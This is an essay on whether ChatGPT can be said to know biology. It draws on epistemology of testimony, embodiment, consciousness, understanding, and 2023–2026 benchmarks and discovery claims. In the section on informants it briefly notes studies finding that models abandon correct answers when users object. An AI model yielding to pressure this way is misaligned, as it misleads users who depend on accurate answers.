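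The platypus also suggests that a word can apply to an unexpected case without changing its meaning. In 1809 the French naturalist Lamarck thought that the platypus was neither a mammal nor a bird. In the 1820s the German anatomist Johann Meckel found milk glands in a female, and after Caldwell discovered the eggs in 1884, zoologists accepted that some mammals lay them. They had assumed that all mammals bear live young, and they corrected that assumption without giving "mammal" a new meaning. Similarly, we may have assumed that every knower has a body because every knower we had met had one. If having a body isn't part of what "knows" means, "ChatGPT knows biology" could be true in the old sense of the word.

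Yildirim and Paul make the weaker claim that instrumental knowledge must include some worldly content to count as knowledge in the ordinary sense. On their account, "ChatGPT knows biology" is already true in the instrumental sense, and how far it is true in the ordinary sense depends on how much of a world model the network has.

But their standard for the old sense may be too high. Many people know that platypuses are mammals because a teacher told them so, but don't know which features make an animal a mammal. It is hard to say what world model of objects and forces they could be using. Mathematical knowledge is even harder to explain this way, since 2 + 2 = 4 isn't about physical things. If these people know what they seem to know, at least some ordinary knowledge is not worldly.

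### Must the knower have been there?

A stricter requirement, that a knower must have observed what it knows about, is certainly wrong for people. Thagard points out that people who have never seen an elephant know that elephants have trunks. People also know about trilobites, though no one has seen a living one, and almost everyone who knows that platypuses lay eggs learned it from a book, a screen or another person.

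In 2019 Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked people who had been blind from birth to sort animals by appearance. They agreed substantially with sighted people about size, shape and skin texture, and least about colour. This was surprising, because sighted people found colour the easiest of these features to put into words. The blind participants appeared to infer an animal's appearance from its kind and habitat, rather than repeat descriptions they had heard. A bat, for example, would have the fur of a mammal and the shape of a bird.

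However, they had touched fur and held things of different shapes. A defender of embodiment can say that a knower needs *some* experience of the world to ground its words, though not necessarily experience of platypuses. Cappelen and Dever attack this weaker requirement too. They point out that most people think a god could know things without a body, and that nobody thinks research on embodied cognition disproves God's existence. This shows at most that a bodiless knower isn't a contradiction. Since believers don't suppose that God learned about the world by predicting text, it gives no reason to think that a language model is such a knower.

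Cappelen and Dever's main reply is that ChatGPT is already in contact with the world. Shanahan had argued that nothing has beliefs about our world unless it can update them in light of evidence from that world. Cappelen and Dever told ChatGPT that a bag held 999 large red marbles and one small blue one, and that they had drawn one at random. ChatGPT was 99.9% confident that the marble was red. When they added that the marble was small, it lowered this to 0%. A critic will say that ChatGPT received only more text. Cappelen and Dever answer that being told something is a way of encountering a new fact, and that people's contact with the world is also indirect, because it goes through the eyes and ears.

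The critic might then point out that a person who doubts what she has heard can go and look, while a model can only collect more testimony. Cappelen and Dever reply that more testimony can settle a doubt about testimony, and that anyone who distrusts all of it could equally distrust all her senses. The history of the platypus suggests that more testimony isn't always enough. Aboriginal Australians told European naturalists that the animal laid eggs, but some of the naturalists didn't believe them, and the argument lasted for decades until Caldwell's discovery ended it. So somebody has to look, but it doesn't follow that everyone who knows must have looked. The naturalists who stayed in London knew that platypuses lay eggs once they had good reason to trust Caldwell's report.

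### Cameras, tools and laboratories

If a lack of senses were what kept language models from knowing things, engineers could supply the senses. Thagard notes that xAI has been training Grok on data from the cameras in Tesla cars. When a user photographs an animal on a riverbank and asks ChatGPT what it is, the answer depends on that particular animal as well as on what people have written about its species.

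Some models also affect what happens in a laboratory. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory that makes proteins without living cells. GPT-5 proposed mixtures of ingredients for making a protein, robots made and tested the mixtures, and the results went back to GPT-5, which proposed the next batch. The companies said that after six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the cost of making the protein had fallen by 40%.

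GPT-5's outputs changed the contents of the test tubes, and its next outputs depended on the effects, so it had access to the kind of link between action and outcome that Goddu and colleagues say prediction leaves out. They would probably answer that the companies ran the experiments and used GPT-5 as an instrument, because only the companies wanted cheaper protein. If so, adding cameras and robots will never satisfy them, since they require a living thing with needs, and a body matters to them mainly because living things have one.

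Freire and colleagues offer "agentic tool" as a category between the map and the agent. Such a tool can pursue goals with some independence, but people set its goals and limits, and the term doesn't imply human-like intentions. "Agentic tool" describes the laboratory system better than "map" does. The category leaves open whether such a tool knows anything, but it rules out arguing that the tool can't know because whatever isn't a full agent does nothing.

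There is another reason to doubt that a lack of senses is what keeps ChatGPT from knowing things. Suppose it doesn't know that platypuses lay eggs, and OpenAI then connects it to a camera in a London office. Its answer about the eggs would be the same as before and come from the same training, so it would be odd if the camera had turned that answer into knowledge. A camera in a platypus burrow would supply evidence about the eggs, but most people who know that platypuses lay eggs have never had such evidence either.

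### Must the knower be conscious?

A thing could have a body without being aware of anything, as a robot vacuum cleaner presumably does, so consciousness is a separate requirement. Thagard lists the lack of consciousness among the arguments against knowledge in AI. He also reports that some researchers think generative AI is already conscious and others expect it to be soon. We can suppose, for the sake of argument, that it isn't.

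Some knowledge clearly depends on experience. In a story by the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson, a scientist called Mary has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room and has learned all the science of colour from books and a black-and-white television. Most people think that when she first sees a ripe tomato, she learns what it is like to see red. Similarly, ChatGPT may not know what it is like to touch a platypus. But Jackson takes for granted that Mary already knew all the science from books and a screen, and biology consists mostly of that kind of knowledge.

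Mary was conscious in her room, and the philosopher Declan Smithies argues that justification itself requires consciousness. One of his examples is blindsight, which can follow damage to the part of the brain that processes vision. Patients say they see nothing in part of their field of view, yet when they have to guess whether a line there is upright or flat, some are right far more often than chance. Smithies holds that they have no justification for believing that the line is upright, because nothing in their experience supports it. On this view, a system with no experience would have no justified beliefs. A reliabilist would say that the patients' guesses could amount to knowledge if they were reliable enough, so people's judgments about the example mostly follow the views they already held.

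The usual reply to the claim that knowledge requires awareness is that people are not conscious of most of what they know at any given moment. A biologist still knows that platypuses lay eggs while she is thinking about her car or in a dreamless sleep. Her knowledge consists in something her brain has stored and can use, and a trained network also stores something it can use.

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle argued that an unconscious state is mental only if it could become conscious. A sleeping biologist can wake up and think about platypuses, but nothing in an unconscious network could become conscious. So this example shows that a person can know something without being aware of it at the time, but leaves open whether a thing that is never aware of anything could know it.

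But Searle needs to explain what the possibility of awareness adds. Philosophers use the word "zombie" for a being who behaves exactly like a conscious person and whose brain works in the same way, but who has never had an experience. They disagree about whether zombies are possible. If the first biologist had a zombie twin, the twin's students would pass the same exams, and a zoo that followed her advice would raise the same number of young platypuses. Anyone who denies that the twin knows any biology has to say what is missing from her grasp of biology, rather than from her life. Searle would say that her states are not *about* platypuses at all, which returns the argument to whether ChatGPT's words mean anything.

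Ordinary usage gives the requirement little support. In 2008 Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked people how natural different sentences about a company sounded. People were comfortable with sentences saying that the company knew or intended something, such as that Acme Corp. knows it can't compete with a rival, and much less comfortable with sentences saying that it was feeling upset. So they seem willing to ascribe knowledge where they would not ascribe feelings. But "Acme knows" may just mean that the people who run Acme know, and those people are conscious.

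## What does it take to know a whole subject such as biology?

Most of the arguments so far concern single facts, such as that platypuses lay eggs. But even if ChatGPT knows a million such facts, it might not know biology, just as a student who has memorized a million flash cards might not.

Philosophers discuss what such a student lacks under the heading of "understanding". Jonathan Kvanvig, an American philosopher, argued in 2003 that understanding a subject means grasping how its parts explain and support each other, and that a person could know each part separately without doing so. Catherine Elgin added that the parts need not all be true. Geneticists learn early on that if two versions of a gene, A and a, have frequencies p and q, the pairs AA, Aa and aa occur in the proportions

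p² + 2pq + q² = 1.

This formula holds exactly only in an infinitely large population that mates at random and in which natural selection has no effect. No real population meets these conditions. Biologists use the formula anyway, because when real platypuses depart from it, the cause may be something interesting, such as inbreeding.

The philosopher Alison Hills describes understanding as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why something is so can follow an explanation of it, put the explanation in her own words, and reason the same way about a similar case. Suppose a teacher shows a pupil how to calculate the share of people who carry the gene for a recessive condition without having the condition. If one person in a hundred has it, then q² = 0.01, so q = 0.1 and 2pq = 0.18, and 18% of people are carriers. If the pupil can then work out that about 4% are carriers for a condition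 that affects one person in 2,500, she has learned more than the first answer.

Somebody who knows biology also has some idea of what biologists don't yet know, and perhaps some skill at lab work. A language model could do well on some of these and badly on others.

### Exam questions

The evidence for recall is strong and goes back some years. For *Evaluating the Potential of Leading Large Language Models in Reasoning Biology Questions* (2023), Gong, Holmes and colleagues wrote 108 multiple-choice questions on molecular biology, laboratory techniques and the engineering of microbes, and two biology professors checked them. GPT-4 averaged 90 points, and the four other models averaged between 70 and 80. On *BioEVAL* (2026), a set of expert-selected questions on bioengineering, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with 90%, and several other models scored above 85%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more than a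 year old by then, so tests like this leave newer models little room to improve.

Companies more often quote scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very hard multiple-choice science questions. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) lists GPQA scores of 53.6% for GPT-4o, 85.7% for GPT-5 and 94.2% for Claude Opus 4.7. When OpenAI had people with doctorates answer the Diamond questions in 2024, they got about 70%. But only 19 of the questions are about biology, and the rest are about physics and chemistry. A score of 94.2% means 11 or 12 wrong answers, so a model with that score could have got anywhere from about 40% to 100% of the biology questions right, depending on how many of its mistakes were in biology.

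A newer test is closer to what biologists do at work. In April 2026 Anthropic published *Evaluating Claude's bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench*, which tests Claude on the computer analysis of biological data. According to TokenFeed's *Claude now matches human experts at bioinformatics per Anthropic*, human experts could solve 76 of the problems, but none of the experts consulted could solve another 23. Claude Mythos Preview solved 82.6% of the first group, which Anthropic regards as matching the experts, and 30% of the second. So it solved about seven problems that no expert could, and failed on about thirteen that experts had solved. Anthropic wrote the test and sells the model, so it would be useful for others to repeat the comparison.

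### Reworded questions and missing answers

A high score means less if a small change to the questions lowers it. Gong and colleagues gave each model the same questions five times, with differently worded instructions. GPT-4's results were fairly stable, with an average correlation of 0.87 between trials, compared with 0.57 to 0.67 for the other models. But the researchers varied only the instructions, so these results don't show whether changing the questions would lower the scores.

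In 2025 Suhana Bedi and colleagues made a harsher change to 68 medical exam questions by replacing the right option with "None of the other answers". A doctor who knows the answer should notice that it is missing. All six models did worse, by 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 38 for Llama 3.3. The two models that reason in writing before they answer lost the least. The others may often have been picking the most familiar option. Some of the drop probably comes from the format, since people also find it harder to reject every option than to recognise the right one.

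A model may also get an altered question wrong because it lacks knowledge outside the subject being tested. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes a psychological test of understanding beliefs, in which somebody finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and the question is what she thinks is inside. When Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still answered as if she couldn't see the popcorn. But other researchers found that many such errors disappeared when the question stated that people can see into transparent bags, so the model may have lacked knowledge about bags rather than beliefs. Similarly, a model that fails on an altered question about platypus burrows may be missing something about soil.

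### Explanations, complete lists and open questions

A correct answer can come with a bad explanation. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a review, reports this from clinical genetics, where specialists use standard codes to classify the evidence on whether a genetic variant causes disease. Models often chose the right code but gave an explanation that was invented or didn't match the experts'. *BioEVAL* also measured how similar explanations were in meaning. The most accurate models generally scored near 0.5, with large differences between questions. That score is hard to interpret because two good explanations of the same fact can have little in common.

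Some questions are easy to ask but require complete knowledge of a small area. For example, how many species of egg-laying mammal live in New Guinea but not in Australia? To answer, one has to know all five living species, the platypus and four echidnas, and where each lives. The answer is three, all long-beaked echidnas. *KnowledgeBerg* (2026) tests models on questions that need such complete coverage and found them far from robust. The models lacked some of the facts they needed, and they also failed to apply facts they had.

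Producing a complete list seems to be harder for models than checking one. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), which isn't about biology, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged 93–96% of proposed answers correctly on one kind of problem. When they had to list the valid answers, GPT-5.1 scored 26 percentage points lower and Opus 8 points lower. The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary use.

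A biologist also knows which questions are still open. Platypus fur glows under ultraviolet light, and nobody has established what the glow is for, if anything. A student who confidently calls it camouflage doesn't know that the question is open, as a specialist would. Knowing what a field hasn't settled is different from being aware of the gaps in one's own knowledge, which the calibration tests measured.

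ChatGPT may also have gaps that neither the student nor the specialist has. *AI for Biologists* (2026) reviews models trained directly on biological data, including which parts of that data they still can't interpret. It adds that a chatbot using one of these models as a tool inherits the model's limits. A version of ChatGPT connected to a protein model could therefore write a fluent answer about a protein that neither system can interpret.

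### Defining a concept and then misusing it

Some biology students define natural selection perfectly and then write that giraffes grew long necks because they needed them. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that models make such mistakes in ways that people don't, and that human exams are therefore unsuitable for testing them.

Their argument starts from the fact that an exam covers only a tiny part of a subject. Let *x* be a possible example of some concept, such as a poem that may or may not be a haiku, and let f(x) be 1 if a person accepts it and 0 if she rejects it. One function, f\*, gets every case right. Examiners look for a small set of questions S, which Mancoridis and colleagues call a keystone, such that for every function *f* that a human being might have,

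if f(x) = f\*(x) for all x in S, then f = f\*.

People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, so a few questions are enough to test whether someone understands it. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, for example, will get every example wrong in the same way. But if a model can misunderstand haikus in ways that no person does, it may pass all these questions and still go wrong elsewhere. This is called "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that Potemkin is supposed to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

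They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, but none from biology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they failed 40% of the time when they had to produce an example, and 40% of the time when they had to edit one. When they had to judge whether an example fitted the concept, they were wrong about 28% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers report this failure rate as 0.55 because they doubled it so that guessing would score 1.

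A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects to the doubling and halves all three rates to correct for it, although the researchers describe doubling only the rate for judging examples. Its better objection is that nobody gave the same tasks to people. Students do memorise definitions they can't apply, as the giraffe example shows, so the claim that a definition is a keystone for humans needs evidence. The argument that models fail in inhuman ways depends on that claim.

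In a second experiment, each model produced an example and later judged whether it fitted the concept. GPT-4o was inconsistent about 32% of the time and the reasoning model o3-mini less than 2% of the time, so this kind of inconsistency isn't a permanent feature of language models. But o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o in a third test, where each model wrote new questions, answered them and graded the answers.

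The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, so models from late 2026 may fail less often. In a 2021 book, Thagard rated the leading AI systems poorly and expected the gaps to last for centuries, but he now writes that he has "never been so wrong so fast."

Studies from 2026 find related problems in medicine and biology. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), models chose the next step in treating cancer patients. In 3.1% to 9.1% of cases, depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned the correct step but the model chose a different one. The paper concludes that the model had the knowledge and failed to act on it. But reasoning that runs through several possible steps will often mention the right one, and a student who lists five treatments hoping one is correct doesn't know which to choose. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest gap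 between reasoning and decision, but only because it committed to a step more readily, often the wrong one.

*SC-Arena* (2026) tested models on single-cell biology, the study of which genes are active in individual cells. General-purpose models were better than specialised ones at describing a cell in prose, but most were worse at naming its type. Every model was poor at predicting what happens when something disturbs a cell. *SC-Arena* calls this pattern "fluent but not faithful". Predicting the effects of a disturbance is hard for biologists too, so poor results on that task show less about the models than poor results on naming cell types do.

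### Talking biology and adding to it

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish *interactional* expertise, the ability to talk about a field as its practitioners do without being able to do the work, from *contributory* expertise, the ability to add to the field. Collins had spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves. In a test reported in 2006, he and one of the physicists answered the same questions, and nine other specialists read both sets of answers without knowing who had written which. Seven couldn't tell, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

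ChatGPT would probably do well in a test like this on many topics in biology. But Collins and Evans think that interactional expertise comes from spending time with practitioners. Someone who only reads the papers has what they call primary source knowledge, and may take seriously a paper that everyone in the field quietly ignores. ChatGPT learned mostly by reading, although what it read included much informal talk among scientists. One could test which kind of knowledge it has by asking it which published results on platypuses specialists no longer trust.

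In September 2026, people began to argue publicly about whether a language model can have contributory expertise. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, Anthropic announced that Claude had found the system with only high-level direction from its scientists. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. The new system centres on a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA.

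The company's scientists gave the agents five examples of such enzymes and told them to look for interesting new ones. Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 agents searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most promising. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme and reported it to the scientists. The company's technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, says that Claude noticed the repeats by reading the DNA sequence itself, and traces this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA.

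Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, replied that he had come across the same enzymes in 2022 and had studied them with colleagues for years. The group called the enzymes "jumbotrons" because they occur in unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. The group hadn't published its results, but according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mestre had shared drafts of his dissertation and a paper with Claude. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, confirmed that he and others had long known of the work. Anthropic answered that it knew of no earlier publication, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists had no access to those conversations.

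Mestre says he can't prove that his data reached the model. He thinks it more likely that Anthropic's scientists put more of their own knowledge into the search than the word "autonomous" suggests. In elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, he also denies that the system resembles CRISPR at all. A description of some of these enzymes may also have been publicly available, because a company he had advised applied for a patent on them in 2023, and applications normally become public after about eighteen months.

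Mestre's priority doesn't settle whether Claude can contribute to biology. In 1900 Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns reported the laws of inheritance that Gregor Mendel had published in 1866. If they worked out the laws for themselves, they showed as much ability as they would have if Mendel hadn't found them first. Historians still argue about how much de Vries owed to reading Mendel. The argument about Claude is similar, because without the exact prompts and a record of the model's training data, outsiders can't tell whether it rediscovered the result or recalled it.

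Even by Anthropic's account, people did much of the work. They chose the enzyme family, supplied the examples and checked the result. Nobody yet knows what the system does. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist in Texas, told CNN that such agents are good at grunt work when experts direct them. But the agent had to judge that this pattern deserved a report, which takes more than counting repeats.

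Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports on a separate project, in which two Claude models designed new proteins for 15 targets with little human help after the first prompt. Overall, more than 20% of the designs were hits, but the share ranged from 90% for some targets to zero for others.

We don't have to resolve any of this before we can say whether ChatGPT knows biology. Most people who know biology, including many biology teachers, have never discovered anything.

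### Describing a procedure and carrying it out

A chatbot can write out the steps for running a gel. *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences* (Buntz, 2025) reports that in October 2025 Anthropic said its model had scored 0.83 on Protocol QA, a set of questions about laboratory procedures, against 0.79 for people. The questions test whether someone understands a written procedure, but not whether they can carry it out by hand.

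In 2001 Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued that knowing how to do something is a kind of propositional knowledge. On their view, a technician knows how to run a gel if there is some method that she knows is a way for her to run one. A pianist who has lost both arms may still know how to play, so ChatGPT's lack of hands doesn't by itself show that it can't know how to run a gel. But Stanley and Williamson add that the technician must think of the method in a practical way, as someone does when ready to use it. Reading about the method may not be enough for that. Yuval Elani, who works on biochemical technologies at Imperial College London, told CNN that a good student does many fiddly tasks almost instinctively, and that robots aren't close to matching this.

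*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, tested how much language models help novices with laboratory work, not what the models know. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of tasks, including growing cells. One group could use language models, and the other had only the internet. The core series was completed by 5.2% of the group with language models and 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference of about one person. In growing cells, 68.8% of the group with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, but that difference could still be due to chance.

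The trial measured what the novices gained, which depended on the novices as well as the models, because they had to ask the right questions, notice when something was going wrong and keep their cultures clean. If they had phoned a Nobel laureate for help and done no better, nobody would conclude that the laureate knew no biology. A large benefit wouldn't have shown that the models knew biology either, since a well-indexed manual can also help a beginner. The trial also used models from mid-2025.

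### How much is enough?

The pass mark at many British universities is 40%, so a student can graduate in biology knowing hardly any botany, and people will still say she knows biology. If knowing biology took only a certain number of correct answers, language models would have met the requirement years ago. Gong and colleagues cite OpenAI's figures for the Biology Olympiad, which put GPT-4 at the 99th percentile and the first ChatGPT at the 31st.

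But examiners use a mark to draw conclusions about questions they didn't ask. A student's gaps usually have an explanation, such as the botany lectures she missed, and outside them her answers are consistent. A model's gaps are harder to predict, as the problems in BioMysteryBench show. The same mark therefore supports fewer conclusions about a model than about a student. This part of Mancoridis and colleagues' argument still holds without a human comparison, because it depends only on the weaker claim that models and people tend to make mistakes in different places.

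The standard for "knows biology" also depends on context, as it does for "tall", since a tall child may be shorter than a short basketball player. A parent who wants help with homework and a hospital that wants a pathologist will use different standards, and both can use the phrase correctly, so there may be no single threshold. Thagard writes that ChatGPT is better at scientific reasoning than people without an advanced university degree. That group includes most biology graduates, so if he is right about biology in particular, ChatGPT meets the standard we ordinarily apply to them. His remark is about science in general, though, and doesn't include a score for biology.

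For everyday purposes, a reasonable standard for knowing biology would require a person or system to explain the central parts of the subject, such as cells, inheritance and evolution, and apply them to new cases, however the question is worded. It wouldn't require knowledge of obscure species, original discoveries or manual laboratory skill. The leading models of 2026 can very probably recall the central concepts. Whether they also apply them reliably is less certain, because the most detailed study of misapplied concepts tested older models and didn't cover biology.

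Ordinary conversation with ChatGPT won't settle whether it knows biology. *AI for Biologists* observes that the limits of language models rarely show, because their training texts cover modern language so densely. Most people ask questions about biology that many others have already answered in writing, so a user could talk to ChatGPT about platypuses for years without finding out how it handles a question that nobody has written about.

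## If people learn biology from ChatGPT, is it a knower or a source like a textbook?

A student asks ChatGPT how a platypus finds food in muddy water. She reads that it closes its eyes, ears and nostrils when it dives, and uses its bill to sense the weak electric fields of its prey. This is correct, and if she believes it, she seems to have learned some biology. Cases like hers suggest a short argument:

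1. People come to know biology from ChatGPT.
2. Nobody can pass on knowledge that they don't have.
3. Therefore ChatGPT knows biology.

The first premise is plausible at least for textbook questions, on which ChatGPT is reliable. Textbooks raise a problem for the second, although it sounds like common sense. People also come to know biology from them, and hardly anyone thinks that a textbook knows biology. A defender can reply that the premise is about speakers, and that the speakers in this case are the people who wrote the textbook and passed on what they knew. But then the defender also has to show that ChatGPT is a speaker and not, like a textbook, a medium for other people's knowledge.

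Many philosophers accept the premise for speakers, holding that a hearer gains knowledge from being told something only if the speaker already had that knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, one of their main reasons is a comparison with memory. A keeper can't remember today that a burrow flooded last year if she never knew it, and in their view she likewise can't learn it from a colleague who doesn't know it.

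### A teacher who doesn't believe what she teaches

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey has a well-known counterexample. Stella, a creationist, teaches nine-year-olds. She admits that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against her and says her belief rests on faith. But she thinks a teacher should present what the evidence supports, so she consults reliable books and tells the class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The children believe her. Lackey holds that they now know this, although Stella doesn't, because she doesn't believe it. If Lackey is right, the second premise is false.

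*On Testimony and Transmission* (Carter and Nickel 2014) reviews the replies, including a dilemma from Robert Audi, who defends the premise. If the children rely on Stella's word alone, they are right by luck, because she would teach whatever the school required. If they also have reason to think that the school teaches only truths, they do know, but not purely because she told them. The first half doesn't fit Stella as Lackey describes her, since she follows the evidence. The second half doesn't help the argument about ChatGPT, because a student with good reason to think that ChatGPT is usually right about basic biology could know about the platypus's bill whether or not ChatGPT does.

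Paul Faulkner proposes a weaker rule, which requires only that someone earlier in the chain knew what is being passed on. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* point out that the biologists behind Stella's books presumably did. Biologists are also behind ChatGPT's training texts, so the student can satisfy this rule even if ChatGPT knows nothing.

Carter and Nickel think that even the weaker rule is too strong. They imagine three physicists whose religion implies that a certain particle doesn't exist. One of them observes it and submits a paper. The other two referee the paper and confirm the result by repeating the experiment, and Stella teaches it. None of the four believes that the particle exists, yet Stella's pupils seem to come to know that it does. The story is far-fetched, but it is hard to say what the pupils lack that knowledge requires.

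Another of their examples is closer to a chatbot. Rupert has lost his voice, so his eight-year-old son Ian phones the internet provider for him and repeats the instructions without understanding them. Rupert learns how to fix his router. Carter and Nickel concede that this isn't a counterexample to the premise, because Ian works more like a voice-message machine than like someone giving testimony. Neither Ian nor Stella has the knowledge that the listener gains. ChatGPT is somewhere between the two. It selects, combines and rewords, which Ian doesn't do, but people disagree about whether it grasps the evidence as Stella does.

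Someone who still accepts the second premise could argue that because ChatGPT knows nothing, nobody comes to know biology on its word alone. The student would then not know how the platypus finds its food until she had checked, although she would have known at once if she had read the same sentence in a library book. This difference is hard to accept, which counts heavily against the premise.

So the argument fails, but its conclusion could still be true. Stella lacks knowledge of human evolution because she rejects it, and ChatGPT may not reject it. Her case even slightly supports the claim that ChatGPT knows biology, because she could pass an exam on evolution and many people would say she knows her biology. A sceptic can similarly know astrology by mastering what astrologers say. If "knows biology" can mean mastery of what biologists say, ChatGPT wouldn't have to believe any of it. However,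 Stella has plenty of other beliefs, as does Jean, who forgot his dates.

### Informants and sources of information

In *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), the British philosopher Edward Craig asked what people need the word "know" for. He answered that everyone depends on others for information and has to pick out the people worth asking. A good informant on a question is within reach, is likely enough to be right, can communicate the answer, and shows some sign by which others can recognise all this. Craig thought the concept of knowledge grew out of the need to mark such people.

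He distinguished informants, who tell us things, from mere sources of information, from which we can work things out. The same person can be either. A keeper who comes in with wet trousers is a source of information if we infer from them that the river is high, and an informant if she tells us so.

A tree's rings are a source of information about its age, but nobody put them there to inform us, and we have to know how to read them. People do make thermometers to inform us, but a thermometer only measures temperature. A textbook's sentences come from informants, who chose what to include with readers in mind, but a reader puzzled by a passage can't ask the book what it means.

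ChatGPT has several marks of an informant. It answers the question the user asked and often addresses the purpose behind it. If a walker asks whether platypuses are venomous because one has just stabbed his hand, it will probably tell him to see a doctor and add that ordinary painkillers may do little for the pain. Craig thought this kind of help was one advantage of asking another person.

ChatGPT also often admits a mistake and gives a better answer when a user points it out. But the studies of belief under pressure found that models also give up correct answers when a user objects. A good informant changes her answer because of the reason for the objection, so a fair test would include some objections that are wrong.

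Saying when it is unsure is a third mark, which the newest models show to very different degrees.

ChatGPT has no way to answer for what it says. A teacher who learns that she told her class something false can correct it the next day. If OpenAI replaces a model that was wrong about a fern with one that is right, nobody tells the people who read the old answer. A teacher also has a reputation to lose. So does OpenAI, but that makes the company answerable, not the chatbot. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger because its website's chatbot had misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

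This lack counts more against calling ChatGPT a full informant than against calling it a knower. Craig himself thought that the concept of knowledge had outgrown its original purpose. We say that a witness who refuses to talk knows who did it, although he is useless as an informant, and a hermit who is accountable to nobody may know a lot about ferns. But reliability and usefulness aren't enough for knowledge. We call a good thermometer accurate without needing to say that it knows the temperature.

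### Is a chatbot's answer testimony?

Some philosophers think testimony is special because the speaker takes responsibility for what she says. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the assurance view, a person who tells you something invites you to trust her and gives you her word. She intends to give you a reason to believe what she says, and she intends you to get that reason by recognising that she is telling you. If ChatGPT has no such intentions, it doesn't tell anyone anything in this sense. OpenAI has also long shown a notice under the chat window that ChatGPT can make mistakes, which doesn't seem like giving one's word.

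Alternatively, we could treat ChatGPT's answer as an instrument reading. Students who read a thermometer rely on what they know about thermometers, and perhaps users of ChatGPT rely on what they know about how accurate it has been. But a thermometer that is accurate at 20 degrees is usually accurate at 21, whereas ChatGPT may be right about platypuses and wrong about an obscure fern. People also argue with ChatGPT and ask it to explain its answers, which they don't do with a thermometer.

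In 2020, Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller proposed a middle category called quasi-testimony, which allows that machines can testify under some conditions, though not as people do. They listed four differences: machine assertions were not playful, were scripted for a narrow context, had different kinds of errors, and did not come from a being with moral worth. ChatGPT, released two years later, can write limericks and change the subject whenever the user does, so the first two differences have largely disappeared. The other two remain, assuming ChatGPT has no moral worth.

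In 2013, before modern chatbots, Philip Nickel suggested that a program can write a new message while law or custom makes somebody else responsible for it, as when a spokesman speaks for a minister. He called this proxy speech, and the Air Canada decision fits this description well.

DuVall (2026) argues in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* that a language model can be a credible expert under the right conditions but not a credible ordinary testifier, so a belief that rests merely on its word is not justified. This makes more sense if the two kinds of trust have different grounds, even though we usually trust experts more than strangers. We can check an expert's record, but we believe a stranger who tells us the way to the station without checking anything. Philosophers who defend that default sometimes appeal to a general human tendency to tell the truth, which ChatGPT can't have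 by virtue of being human. Those who reject the default cite cases such as a notebook dropped by aliens and written in what looks like English. It would be foolish to believe the notebook's reports of hungry tigers. Someone who knew nothing about ChatGPT would be in a similar position, but few users are, because they have compared its answers with other sources or know people who have.

Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) set this question aside in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*. They acknowledge the dispute over whether AI systems have justified beliefs or intend to communicate, but they define an "epistemic AI agent" by its behavior. Such an agent pursues goals such as finding things out without constant human direction, and it changes what information people have. This definition is sensible for people who want to make such systems safe, but a system could meet it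 without knowing anything, just as a thermometer provides information about the temperature without knowing it.

### Does the knowledge belong to the authors?

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, think that discussion of models as intelligent agents rests on a misconception. In their view, large models belong with writing, print and library catalogues, which let people use information that others have gathered. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing, through the technology, with thousands of earlier applicants and with the people who rated the model's answers. They compare the chatbot's personality to Peter Rabbit, since both are made-up agents that make information easier to take in. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi likewise call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated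 agents in the making.

Farrell and colleagues don't discuss who knows biology, but their view suggests that the student learned about the platypus's bill from the zoologists who discovered its electric sense in the 1980s and the writers who described it. ChatGPT gave her access to their knowledge, as a library would have. Hila (2024) similarly says in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that models reliably transmit information, but that other people have already established its justification.

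The obvious reply is that ChatGPT, unlike a library, composes answers to new questions. A teacher can ask it for three questions that would lead a pupil who thinks platypuses are ducks to see her mistake, and it will write them, though perhaps no book contains them.

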